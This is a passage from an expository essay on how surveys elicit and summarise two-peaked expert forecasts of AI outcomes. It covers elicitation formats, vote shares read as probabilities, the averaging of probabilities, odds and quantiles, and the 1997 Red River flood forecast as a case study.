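A survey can avoid fitted curves by asking respondents to divide 100% among a set of outcomes. Grace and colleagues did this with five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so someone who expects one extreme or the other can write 45, 5, 0, 5 and 45. No other question in their survey could record a two-peaked distribution of outcomes.

The format also seems to affect how many experts appear very worried. On average, respondents put 9% on "extremely bad" outcomes but answered 16.2% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because that question had respondents assume that HLMI would exist. The medians were both 5%, so the difference comes from people with higher estimates. Perhaps people put less probability on the worst outcome when they have to divide it among five outcomes. The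 direct question may equally inflate estimates by mentioning no other outcome.

For quantities such as dates or growth rates, the equivalent is to place chips or balls in bins, often called the roulette method. *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* (Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller, 2021) compared it with four other formats. About 3,600 people saw 100 results of imaginary local elections, each for about half a second. The researchers drew the results from a distribution they had chosen, so they knew what an accurate answer would look like. Each participant then described the likely results in one of the five formats. Those using bins clicked plus and minus signs to place 100 balls and could see the distribution take shape.

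Leemann and colleagues took this format from an earlier experiment, in which 619 adults saw a sequence of 100 numbers between 1 and 10. Some then filled ten bins with 100 balls. Others answered direct questions, such as what the 11th or 90th ball would be if all 100 lay in order of size. Percentiles read off the bins were wrong by 0.94 on average, compared with 2.09 for the direct answers. About 60% of the people who answered directly gave values that did not consistently rise from the lowest ball to the highest, a mistake that is impossible with bins. Direct answers also produced ranges that were much too narrow, holding 48% to 65% of the balls when they were meant to hold 80%. Ranges read off the bins held about 82%.

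In the later comparison, Leemann and colleagues recommended a different format, taken from the economist Charles Manski. Respondents answer five short questions, giving the most likely value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and then the probability that goes with each bound. The researchers found the format reliable and easy to use.

That recommendation doesn't carry over to two-peaked forecasts. Participants in both experiments saw only distributions that were flat or had one peak, and Leemann and colleagues fitted single-peaked curves to all the answers. The Manski format also assumes there is one most likely value. The researcher with the long gap would have to name a year between 2 and 14, and her bounds would not show that the middle is empty. Bins can record the gap, but nobody in these experiments had to report one, so we don't know how accurately people do this.

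Bins have drawbacks too. Placing 100 balls takes many clicks, and someone has to program the tool. The designer must also choose the bins before knowing what people think. If the top bin for economic growth is "above 5%", forecasts of 6% and 30% look the same. If the bins run from 0% to 100% growth in steps of 10, almost everyone will use only the first two. Respondents may also take the range on offer as a clue to what is reasonable. And when each ball is worth 1%, nobody can express a probability of 0.1%, which is about the risk sceptics assign to an AI catastrophe.

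### Scenarios and their weights

A forecaster who has two different worlds in mind can describe them one at a time. The survey collects a conditional forecast for each scenario and the probability that the scenario will come about, which is its weight. The overall forecast is a mixture:

p(y) = w₁ × p₁(y) + w₂ × p₂(y) + …

Here p₁(y) is the probability of outcome y in the first scenario, w₁ is the weight of that scenario, and the weights add up to 100%.

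Suppose an economist gives a 70% chance that AI remains a useful tool, and in that case expects yearly growth of around 2%, with a 50% chance that it falls between 1.5% and 2.5%. The economist gives the other 30% to AI that automates research, and in that case expects growth of around 15%, with a 50% chance that it falls between 12% and 18%. If each scenario is drawn as a bell curve and the two are combined according to their probabilities, the forecast has two clear peaks. If the survey had asked only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the overall forecast, the economist should have answered about 1.7%, 2.4% and 11%. An analyst would probably have drawn those as one peak with a long tail.

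Scenarios also make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts with different overall forecasts may agree on what would happen in each scenario and differ only on how likely each scenario is, or the other way round.

A survey that asks experts to weight scenarios can itself create the two peaks. If the only choices are "AI stalls" and "AI transforms everything", almost anyone's combined forecast will have two peaks, even if they expect something in between. A fair survey needs a middle scenario, and its scenarios together have to cover every possibility.

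The scenarios in the first wave of Murphy and colleagues' panel included a middle one, "moderate progress". But in the lowest, "slow progress", AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critique, objected that this left no option for anyone who expected AI to stagnate. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered slower progress, and that some panelists believed the slow scenario had already been reached. Both could be right, but then the "slow" answers combine very different expectations, and a tall bar for "slow" is hard to interpret.

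### When a share of votes became a probability

A more serious problem with this question is that its weights were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had taken place. The average forecast was 23% for "rapid progress" and 28% for "slow progress". The report, first released on 10 November 2025, presented these figures as probabilities, with the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

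As the critique pointed out, a share of votes differs from a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, and is almost certainly not 55%.

An example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks that the panel is fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance. Asked how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", she should answer 36%:

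0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361

Now suppose she has to forecast the share of votes, as the real panelists did. Imagine a panel of 57 people, of whom she expects 49 to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. Her best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the square of the error, she should give the mean, which is 37%:

(0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 = 0.373

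If they penalise the absolute error, she should give the median. She thinks 13 votes is the more likely result, so the median is 13 out of 57, or 23%. This matches her probability of rapid progress only by coincidence. She should still answer 23% if she put that probability at 1% or 49%, but switch to 86% if she put it above 50%.

So the same belief can lead to answers of 23%, 36% or 37%, depending on the question and the scoring. The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes 37% the best answer in this example. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during a long survey, and at least one has since said that he misread the question. The average of 23% may therefore combine answers to several questions, and nobody can convert it into a probability of rapid progress.

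The example also contains a two-peaked forecast, in which the panelist expects either 13 votes or 49. She can give only one number, and if she is scored by squared error, her best answer is about 21 votes, which she doesn't expect at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording by early December 2025. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now says the average expert expects that 23% of panelists "will say the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The report has a similar correction.

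The author who replied to the critique, speaking for himself rather than the institute, defended the question. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so there will be no plain fact to score the forecasts against. The panel's vote gives the institute a measurable result, which lets it reward accuracy. He also argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions on the panel covered a wider range of outcomes.

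This is a good reason to ask experts about the panel's future opinion, but not to stop asking for their own probabilities. A survey can ask for both. The experts' own probabilities would serve as the scenario weights, and their forecasts of the panel's opinion could be scored in 2030. The difference between the two answers matters to anyone who combines the weights with conditional forecasts. The institute's median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If we treat all progress that isn't rapid as slow, a weight of 23% on rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, while a weight of 37% gives 5.0%.

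The Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer format in its 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists' answers on whether AGI would arrive this century were real probabilities, though of a majority verdict by the panel rather than of AGI itself. The survey also asked about the date separately, so panelists didn't have to fit "never" into a timeline.

### Percentages or odds

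The largest known effect of format on extinction forecasts comes from the institute's survey of the public, which accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians given as percentages.

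The survey can't show whether the odds or the examples had the greater effect, because both changed at once. Several of the examples were extremely rare events, which may have led respondents to think of extinction as extremely rare too. Percentages, by contrast, may raise estimates, since people rarely use them for anything much below 1%. To separate the causes, researchers would have to show the rare examples as percentages to one group and everyday examples as odds to another.

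It is also unclear how much of this applies to experts. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. An effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate 750-fold.

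A chart meant to show whether there are two camps should never combine answers from the two formats. The public's two medians for extinction are 13.6 apart in log-odds, while the sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration started 5.8 apart. A pollster who gave half the public each format and pooled the answers would find a much wider gap than the one between those experts, even though the two halves held the same opinions.

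Percentages and odds can each distort answers. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, respondents who think the risk is 1 in 10,000 have to choose between 0% and 1%. Odds solve that problem but are easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the bigger number for the bigger risk. Respondents who fill in the X in "1 in X" could make the same mistake and end up at the wrong end of the scale. The paper recommends giving readers a statistic in more than one format, and a survey could do the same with each answer. Someone who types 5% would see "5 in 100, or 1 in 20" and could then change it.

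### Open questions

Respondents can also answer in their own words. University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and few named existential risk. This is compatible with the surveys in which the median researcher gives extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and considers widespread false information almost certain may well name false information. Respondents name only their main worry, and they can choose it because it is likely, close at hand or part of their own work.

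The survey by Grace and colleagues that produced the 5% median also asked about worrying scenarios. Of the respondents who rated them, 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Grace and colleagues note that these ratings don't distinguish scenarios people find especially likely from those they find especially disastrous. The London question has the same limitation, so it is evidence of what researchers are thinking about but can neither confirm nor refute a p(doom).

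Open questions are most useful before and after the numerical ones. Asked beforehand, they can supply the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. Open questions asked afterwards can help explain a strange number. If someone's forecast has two peaks, a sentence or two from them may show whether they have two distinct futures in mind or misunderstood the question. Murphy and colleagues ask for such reasons with every forecast and collected 1.7 million words of them in three waves.

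### What a survey has to collect

Two peaks can show only if the survey's questions cover the range between them. Three probabilities are enough to describe the forecast of the researcher with the long gap: 60% before year 14, 0% from year 14 to year 80, and 40% after that. But an organiser can't know in advance where each person's gap will be. Bins solve this by covering the whole range. A quicker method is to ask for a low, a middle and a high value, and then whether any range between them is very unlikely. Respondents should see the resulting curve and be able to correct it, because only they know whether it matches their beliefs. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later drew from them.

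For the overall effect of AI, the survey should have experts divide 100% among a full set of outcomes from very good to very bad. It should include a separate question on extinction, in a format that allows answers far below 1%. If it uses scenarios, it should include a middle scenario and a "none of these" option, and collect each expert's own weights.

The organisers then have to keep every individual answer as it was before any fitting or averaging, and should keep each person's answers to different questions linked. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the people who expect AGI soon are also the ones who fear extinction, or whether a group's two peaks come from two camps or from many experts who each see two different futures as likely. The data should also record which version of each question a person received and how the organisers recruited them.

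All this takes time that experts may not have. Murphy and colleagues' panel members already spend a median of 44 minutes on five or six questions and are paid about $167. An organiser who can't ask for more could use the full format for the one or two questions where a second peak would change a decision, and percentiles for the rest. Keeping the individual answers takes almost no work, but publishing them can be harder because prominent experts may be recognisable from their profession and employer. Organisers could remove names and give only broad professional groups, which would protect most experts and still let others check for a second peak.

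## What do averages, medians and ranges do to a two-peaked forecast?

Few readers will look through hundreds of individual survey answers, so someone has to summarise them. That usually means combining the experts' forecasts into one and then reducing it to a number or a range, and either step can remove a peak.

### Three averages of one divided panel

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction. Five say 0.1% and five say 30%. The mean is 15.05%, which none of them believes. It is about half the higher estimate and about 150 times the lower one.

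Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds (o), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n experts and convert the result back:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the experts' log-odds. The odds here are 0.001 and 0.429, so the pooled odds are 0.0207 and the pooled probability is 2.0%, which is also a view nobody holds.

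The median has no single value, because any number between 0.1% and 30% has five experts on each side. Most software reports the midpoint, which here equals the mean. Adding an eleventh expert would make the median either 0.1% or 30%, depending on which group that expert joined.

| | Ten experts | An eleventh says 0.1% | An eleventh says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.05% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
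| Median | anything from 0.1% to 30% | 0.1% | 30% |

Medians can also jump when opinions change only a little. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the danger of superhuman AI. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it, although 54 of the 89 did not change their answer and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

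The choice of average also affects comparisons between groups. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the talk, the Harvard audience's median was ten times the researchers' median, but its mean was only about three times theirs. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A journalist could correctly report the researchers' view as either "5%" or "16%".

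### Averaging probabilities or odds

The mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most in how they treat very low answers. If the five sceptics said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be about 15%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.0% to 0.2%. This sensitivity to very low answers is an advantage if the sceptics have good evidence for their extra certainty, but a serious weakness if they are just overconfident.

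One argument for averaging log-odds is that it is consistent with Bayes' rule. If all ten experts learn something that doubles the odds each gives to extinction, the pooled odds double too, and the pooled probability rises from 2.0% to 4.0%. The mean probability rises from 15.05% to 23.2%, whereas doubling its odds would give 26.2%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with an example of three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event a third. The same problem would arise with the five outcomes in the survey by Grace and colleagues, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", if an analyst pooled each outcome separately by its odds. Rescaling the results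 to 100% fixes the total, but the essay objects that the probability of one event then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

Readers of the essay raised good objections to averaging probabilities. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believes it will waste a lot of money on tickets. One reader simulated experts who look at the same developing evidence at different times. Those who look later tend to be better informed and give more extreme answers, and in this model averaging log-odds beats averaging probabilities. Readers also reported that log-odds averages and medians had beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus, though nobody can run that comparison for human extinction.

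Both averages are wrong if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Together they have twice as much evidence, so the correct combined probability is 10%, below both estimates. The organiser can't use a formula to work out from the two estimates whether this has happened, and has to ask the experts what they based their answers on.

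Extreme answers also make the geometric mean of odds hard to use with AI surveys. Adamczewski considered it for the timeline answers collected by Grace and colleagues and found it unusable, because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, however many others say 30%, and if someone else says 100% the result is undefined. Analysts can replace these answers with a less extreme limit, but then the limit determines the result. If the five sceptics in the example had all said 0%, the pooled probability would be 6.2% with a limit of 1%, 2.0% with a limit of 0.1% and 0.7% with a limit of 0.01%.

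### Combining whole distributions

Averages, medians and ranges can mislead even more when each expert supplies a full outcome distribution. On a scale where negative numbers are bad outcomes for humanity and positive numbers are good ones, one expert's forecast might be a bell curve centred on −10 and another's a bell curve centred on +10. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, each expert is almost certain that the other is wrong.

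The most common way to combine such forecasts is the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities for each outcome. If Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the outcome will be x or lower, then for k experts

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₖ(x)) / k

The result has two peaks, one at −10 and one at +10, each with half the probability.

Quantile averaging averages the experts' values at each percentile instead. If Qᵢ(α) is the value at percentile α of expert i's forecast, then

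Q(α) = (Q₁(α) + … + Qₖ(α)) / k

The two experts' 5th percentiles, −11.6 and 8.4, average to −1.6. Their medians average to 0 and their 95th percentiles to 1.6. The combined forecast is a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It gives a 90% chance that the outcome falls between −1.6 and 1.6, but each expert gives that range a chance of less than one in a million billion.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. By the law of total variance, the linear pool's variance in the example is 1 (within experts) + 100 (between them) = 101. The variance of the quantile average is 1, and it would still be 1 if the experts' forecasts were centred on −1,000 and +1,000.

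Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, defend averaging quantiles. They showed that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always has a lower variance. They consider this an advantage because averages of probabilities, known as linear pools, are often too wide. In their data from professional forecasters of economic growth and inflation, the quantile average was more accurate. But economists forecasting next year's inflation work from much the same statistics, and their forecasts usually overlap.

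Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether quantile averaging or the linear pool is more accurate. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review studies of electricity prices in which each method was sometimes better and a study of wave heights in which they were about equally accurate. They propose a compromise with an adjustable angle, from 0° for quantile averaging to 90° for the linear pool. In their example, which combines two overlapping bell curves, the result keeps both peaks only if the angle is above about 85°, so even a small step from the linear pool towards quantile averaging can remove a peak.

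Cooke's data are closer to the situation with AI because they come from specialists judging uncertain quantities. The 49 studies involved 530 experts, who also answered 580 test questions from their fields whose answers the organisers knew. A good forecaster's 90% ranges should contain about 90% of the true values. Cooke tested whether each combined forecast's misses could be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, quantile averages failed this test in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with two for linear pools with equal weights.

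In one of the studies where quantile averaging did worst, some of the six experts gave ranges that did not overlap. The quantile average failed overwhelmingly, while the linear pool passed easily. Quantile averaging did well in another study with non-overlapping ranges, but according to Cooke, nobody could have told the two cases apart without knowing the true values. Nobody knows the true values for AI forecasts decades ahead, so the linear pool is the safer choice.

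Quantile averaging is easy to do by accident. Many surveys collect only a few percentiles from each expert, and it seems natural to report the average 25th percentile, the average median and so on. Taking the median of each percentile has a similar effect. In the work-hours forecasts that Murphy and colleagues collected, the middle half of the typical expert's forecast was narrower than that of the pooled forecast, which included the disagreement between experts. Quantile averaging can also reduce accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2021) that pooling the distributions first and then taking the median gave point forecasts 46% better than averaging the experts' medians.

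Cooke does think quantile averaging is appropriate for filling in between two forecasts of different things. If an expert has given forecasts for 2030 and 2040, averaging the two forecasts' percentiles is a reasonable way to estimate what that expert would say for 2035.

Analysts can also take the median of the experts' probabilities at each point. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, found that this gives sharper forecasts than the mean, and better calibrated ones if the experts are independent and well calibrated. Two camps that rule out each other's forecasts don't meet that condition, because they can't both be well calibrated. If six experts expect +10 and five expect −10, the median forecast is that of the six, and it would be the same without the other five.

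This matters for AI timelines because Adamczewski recommends the median for the survey's headline result, though with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. The resulting forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski's suggested wording avoids much of the problem by also stating how far the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance for 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

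### Ranges that cover the gap

A linear pool keeps both peaks, but its usual summaries do not. In the example of the two bell curves, the pool's mean and median are both 0, an outcome that neither expert expects. The median is also unstable. Raising the optimist's weight from 50% to 51% moves the median from 0 to 7.9, but the mean only to 0.2.

Reporting the standard range does not help. A central 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the probability, runs from −11.3 to +11.3 for this pool. More than half of that interval, from −7 to +7, contains only about 0.1% of the probability, but readers who see "−11 to +11" will probably assume that the middle is the most likely part.

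A highest-density region avoids this by including only the likeliest values. It consists of every x for which

f(x) ≥ c

where f is the probability density, the height of the forecast curve, and c is the highest cut-off at which the region still holds the stated share of the probability. The statistician Rob Hyndman described a simple way to calculate it in 1996. An analyst draws thousands of random outcomes from the forecast, works out the height of the curve at each one and keeps the 90% with the greatest heights. For the example, the 90% region is two separate intervals, from −11.6 to −8.4 and from 8.4 to 11.6. Their combined width is 6.6, compared with 22.6 for the central interval, and they leave out the empty middle.

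Highest-density regions can omit a small peak. If the pessimistic peak held 5% of the probability instead of half, the 90% region would lie entirely within the optimistic peak. The median AI researcher gives about a 5% chance of disaster, so a report should state the probability of disaster separately or use a 95% or 99% region.

Highest-density regions also depend on the scale. Measuring the time until an event on a logarithmic scale gives different regions from measuring it in years, although a central interval is the same either way. And a highest-density region can show a gap only if the curve fitted to the expert's answers preserves it.

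### Summaries that keep the shape

The simplest summary of an outcome distribution is the average probability in each category, because this is a linear pool. The median in each category is a much worse summary. Suppose three experts each divide 100% among the five outcomes used by Grace and colleagues.

| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
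| Moderate | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Pessimist | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Mean | 30 | 12 | 17 | 12 | 30 |
| Median | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The means are high at both ends. The medians add up to only 55%, and they make both extremes look less likely than the milder outcomes beside them. Readers cannot tell from the means whether the experts are divided between the extremes or each see both extremes as more likely than the middle, so a report also needs information about individual experts' forecasts.

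A report can summarize the answers to a single probability question by giving the share of experts above several stated thresholds. In the panel of ten, half the experts gave answers above 1%, half above 10%, half above 25% and none above 50%. Because the share stays the same from 1% to 25%, nobody's answer lies between those values. Readers can see this gap without statistical training.

Threshold shares can also show changes that the median does not. Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence in 2022 and 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times, but the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

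The thresholds need careful wording. Many people round their answers to 10%, so "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give quite different shares of respondents. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results. Organisers should also choose the thresholds before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the experts look more worried or more relaxed.

Reporting a median for each camp is clearer still, provided that the camps exist. Here the medians are 0.1% for the sceptics and 30% for the worried. But an analyst who sorts experts by their answers will always find two camps. For example, a single-peaked curve with a median of 5% fits the researchers' answers to the extinction question. Cutting that curve at its median produces a "sceptical" half with a median of about 1% and a "worried" half with a median of about 20%, even though no gap separates them. Analysts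 should define the camps by something other than their answers, such as profession or agreement with a particular argument.

Splitting the variance into uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts is a useful addition to the figures above, but it can't replace them. Disagreement accounts for 99% of the variance in the two-bell-curve example but only 17% in the panel of ten, even though the panel's camps are 300-fold apart.

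### The case for one number

People often have a good reason to want a single figure. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 and a safeguard that would prevent it costs 50. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of extinction is above 5%. It is therefore worth buying at the panel's mean of 15.05%, but not at the 2.0% given by the geometric mean of odds.

If the government thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure. The safeguard then has a 50% chance of preventing an expected loss of 300 and a 50% chance of preventing an expected loss of 1, which averages 150.5, or 15.05% of 1,000. Using the geometric mean of odds would lead the government to turn down a safeguard worth three times its price. The essay on averaging probabilities also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds.

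The mean outcome can mislead a planner even when the mean probability does not. Suppose the two experts with bell curves at −10 and +10 advise a government that can buy insurance for 2, which pays out 8 if the outcome is below −5. The linear pool gives a 50% chance of that, so the insurance is worth 4. A planner who considers only the mean outcome of 0, or who uses the quantile average, will conclude that the insurance never pays out. To calculate expected value, the planner needs to work out the payoff for every outcome and then average the payoffs. Averaging the outcomes first is safe only when the payoff is a straight-line function of the outcome.

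A single probability is also easy to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If extinction doesn't happen by the deadline, the panel's mean scores 0.023, while the ten experts' own scores average 0.045. The mean would also beat the experts' average score if extinction did happen. The same holds for any panel whose members disagree, which is a point in favour of averaging. An organiser can score each camp too, so averaging doesn't require hiding them.

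Adamczewski makes a more practical argument that readers will remember one result whatever the report does, so its writers should choose which one. Grace and colleagues published a survey with separate dates for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations, 69 years apart. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six of them gave only the earlier date, and one gave both.

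That is a good argument for writing the headline oneself, but a headline can have more than one number. Adamczewski's own shortest version is that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. For the panel of ten, "half the experts say 0.1% and half say 30%" is about as short as "the experts say 15%" and much harder to misunderstand.

### When experts should not be combined

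Some critics object to combining expert forecasts at all. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) discusses climate experts whose forecasts differed widely. The central objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct. A linear pool with equal weights treats the two as the same, so if five of ten experts are sceptics, their theory gets a weight of 50%, whatever its merits.

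The objection is especially strong for AI because the mix of experts depends so much on who invites them. If the organiser of the panel of ten had added another ten worried experts, the mean would have risen from 15% to 22.5% without anyone learning anything about AI. Cooke notes that Granger Morgan, a specialist in expert judgment, has also argued against combining experts' distributions unless policy requires it. Morgan discusses when combining makes sense in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014).

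One reply is that policy often does require it. A government that refuses to weigh the camps still has to buy the safeguard or not, and either choice implies a weight. With the figures above, buying is right if the worried camp has more than about a 16% chance of being correct:

w × 30% + (1 − w) × 0.1% > 5%, so w > 16.4%

This break-even weight also answers much of Keith's objection. Analysts can give ministers both camps' estimates and the 16%, and let them judge whether the worried camp deserves at least that much weight. Nobody has to count how many people are in each camp, and people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 16%.

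Another reply is that combined forecasts have a better record than individual ones. In Cooke's data, only 140 of the 530 experts passed the accuracy test, compared with 47 of the 49 equally weighted pools. Someone who instead follows whichever expert seems most convincing will usually do worse than the pool.

Organisers can also weight experts by their accuracy on test questions instead of weighting them equally. This method came first in 40 of the 49 studies on a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, but the comparison favoured it because the same questions determined both the weights and the scores. It is uncertain whether the method would work for AI catastrophe. Organisers could set test questions about next year's AI systems, but an expert who answers those well may have no special insight into whether humanity will keep control of much more powerful systems.

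These replies justify combining forecasts when experts agree on the general picture but differ on details, because averaging then cancels some of their errors. The replies are weaker when experts hold rival theories of what AI is or how it will develop. In that case, a combined figure is still useful for a decision that cannot wait, but the estimates under each theory should appear next to it.

### Which summary for which decision

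The last column gives the answer for the panel of ten or, in the fourth row, for the two bell curves.

| Question | Summary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a safeguard worth its cost? | Mean probability, with the break-even weight | 15%; buy if the worried camp has more than a 16% chance of being right |
| Is it worth investigating why experts disagree? | Median of each camp | 0.1% and 30% |
| Have experts' views changed since the last survey? | Shares above fixed thresholds, with the mean | Half above 10%, none above 50%; mean 15% |
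| Which futures must a plan be able to cope with? | Highest-density region, or the probability of each outcome category | −11.6 to −8.4 and 8.4 to 11.6 |
| How accurate are the forecasters? | Scores for the pool and for each camp | 0.023 for the pool if extinction does not happen, 0.000001 for the sceptics and 0.09 for the worried |

The median of the whole panel is left out because a median is reliable only when many answers lie close to it. Many answers do lie close to the AI researchers' median of 5%, so it would barely move if a few more people answered. It should still be reported with the threshold shares, because it would be 5% whether everyone above it had said 6% or 90%.

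## What went wrong when climate and hazard forecasts were cut to one number or one line?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 can't yet be compared with what happened, so nobody can yet trace the harm from summarizing them badly. Weather and climate forecasts offer more evidence. After floods and hurricanes, investigators have asked residents and officials what they thought the forecast meant, and researchers have tested how people read rainfall projections. Most of these forecasts had one peak. In a few, the models disagreed about the direction of change, and those are the most similar to a two-peaked forecast of AI.

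### A flood forecast of 49 feet

The Red River of the North runs through very flat country in North Dakota and Minnesota and often floods in spring. On 28 February 1997 the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, published two possible crests for Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, which lie on opposite banks. It forecast that the river would reach 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if an average amount fell. The agency later noted in *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its review of the flood, that it had given no figure for above-average precipitation.

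In April the river crested at 54.35 feet. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), water covered nearly 90% of the area, and losses in the two cities came to $3.6 billion.

The figure of 49 feet was roughly a median. In *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, the agency counted 12 years with such outlooks, including 1997, and the river had reached or passed the higher figure in six of them. A well-informed resident would therefore have seen about an even chance of the water rising above 49 feet.

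Few people read it that way. Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers in May 1997 and later published *Who decides?* (1999), on forecasts and responsibilities in the flood. Some of them thought the crest would fall between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others took 49 feet as a ceiling or an exact prediction, and those who allowed for error estimated it at 1 to 6 feet. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page in an online oceanography textbook, quotes these findings and a local newspaper that had reported a "maximum 49-foot crest". The mayor of East Grand Forks said "We relied on that prediction" in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

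Repeating the forecast made it seem more certain than it was. The agency gave the same figure in February and March. After a blizzard struck on 5 and 6 April, forecasters kept citing that figure while they worked out the storm's effect, which took until 14 April. This could easily suggest that the blizzard had made no difference. In 1979 the agency had also forecast 49 feet, the river had crested at 48.8, and the city had survived. Many residents therefore found the new forecast reassuring, though forecasters had thought a number above the record would alarm them.

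Officials added a 3-foot margin to the 49-foot forecast and prepared for 52 feet. The National Research Council notes that records of earlier floods at East Grand Forks suggested forecast errors of about 10%, or 5 feet. As a rough illustration, if we treat that as the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on 49 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was 27%. Officials told that their defences had a one-in-four chance of failing might have made other plans. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to protect the rest, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything.

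The single-peaked forecast of the water level implied a two-peaked forecast of the damage. Damage would be small if the water stayed below the top of the dikes, but most of the city would flood if it went over. Forecasts of AI could work the same way. An expert might have a single-peaked forecast of how capable AI systems will be in 2035 and still expect either a good or a terrible outcome, if safeguards work up to some level of capability and fail beyond it. A report on capabilities alone would then leave out the two peaks that matter most to a government.

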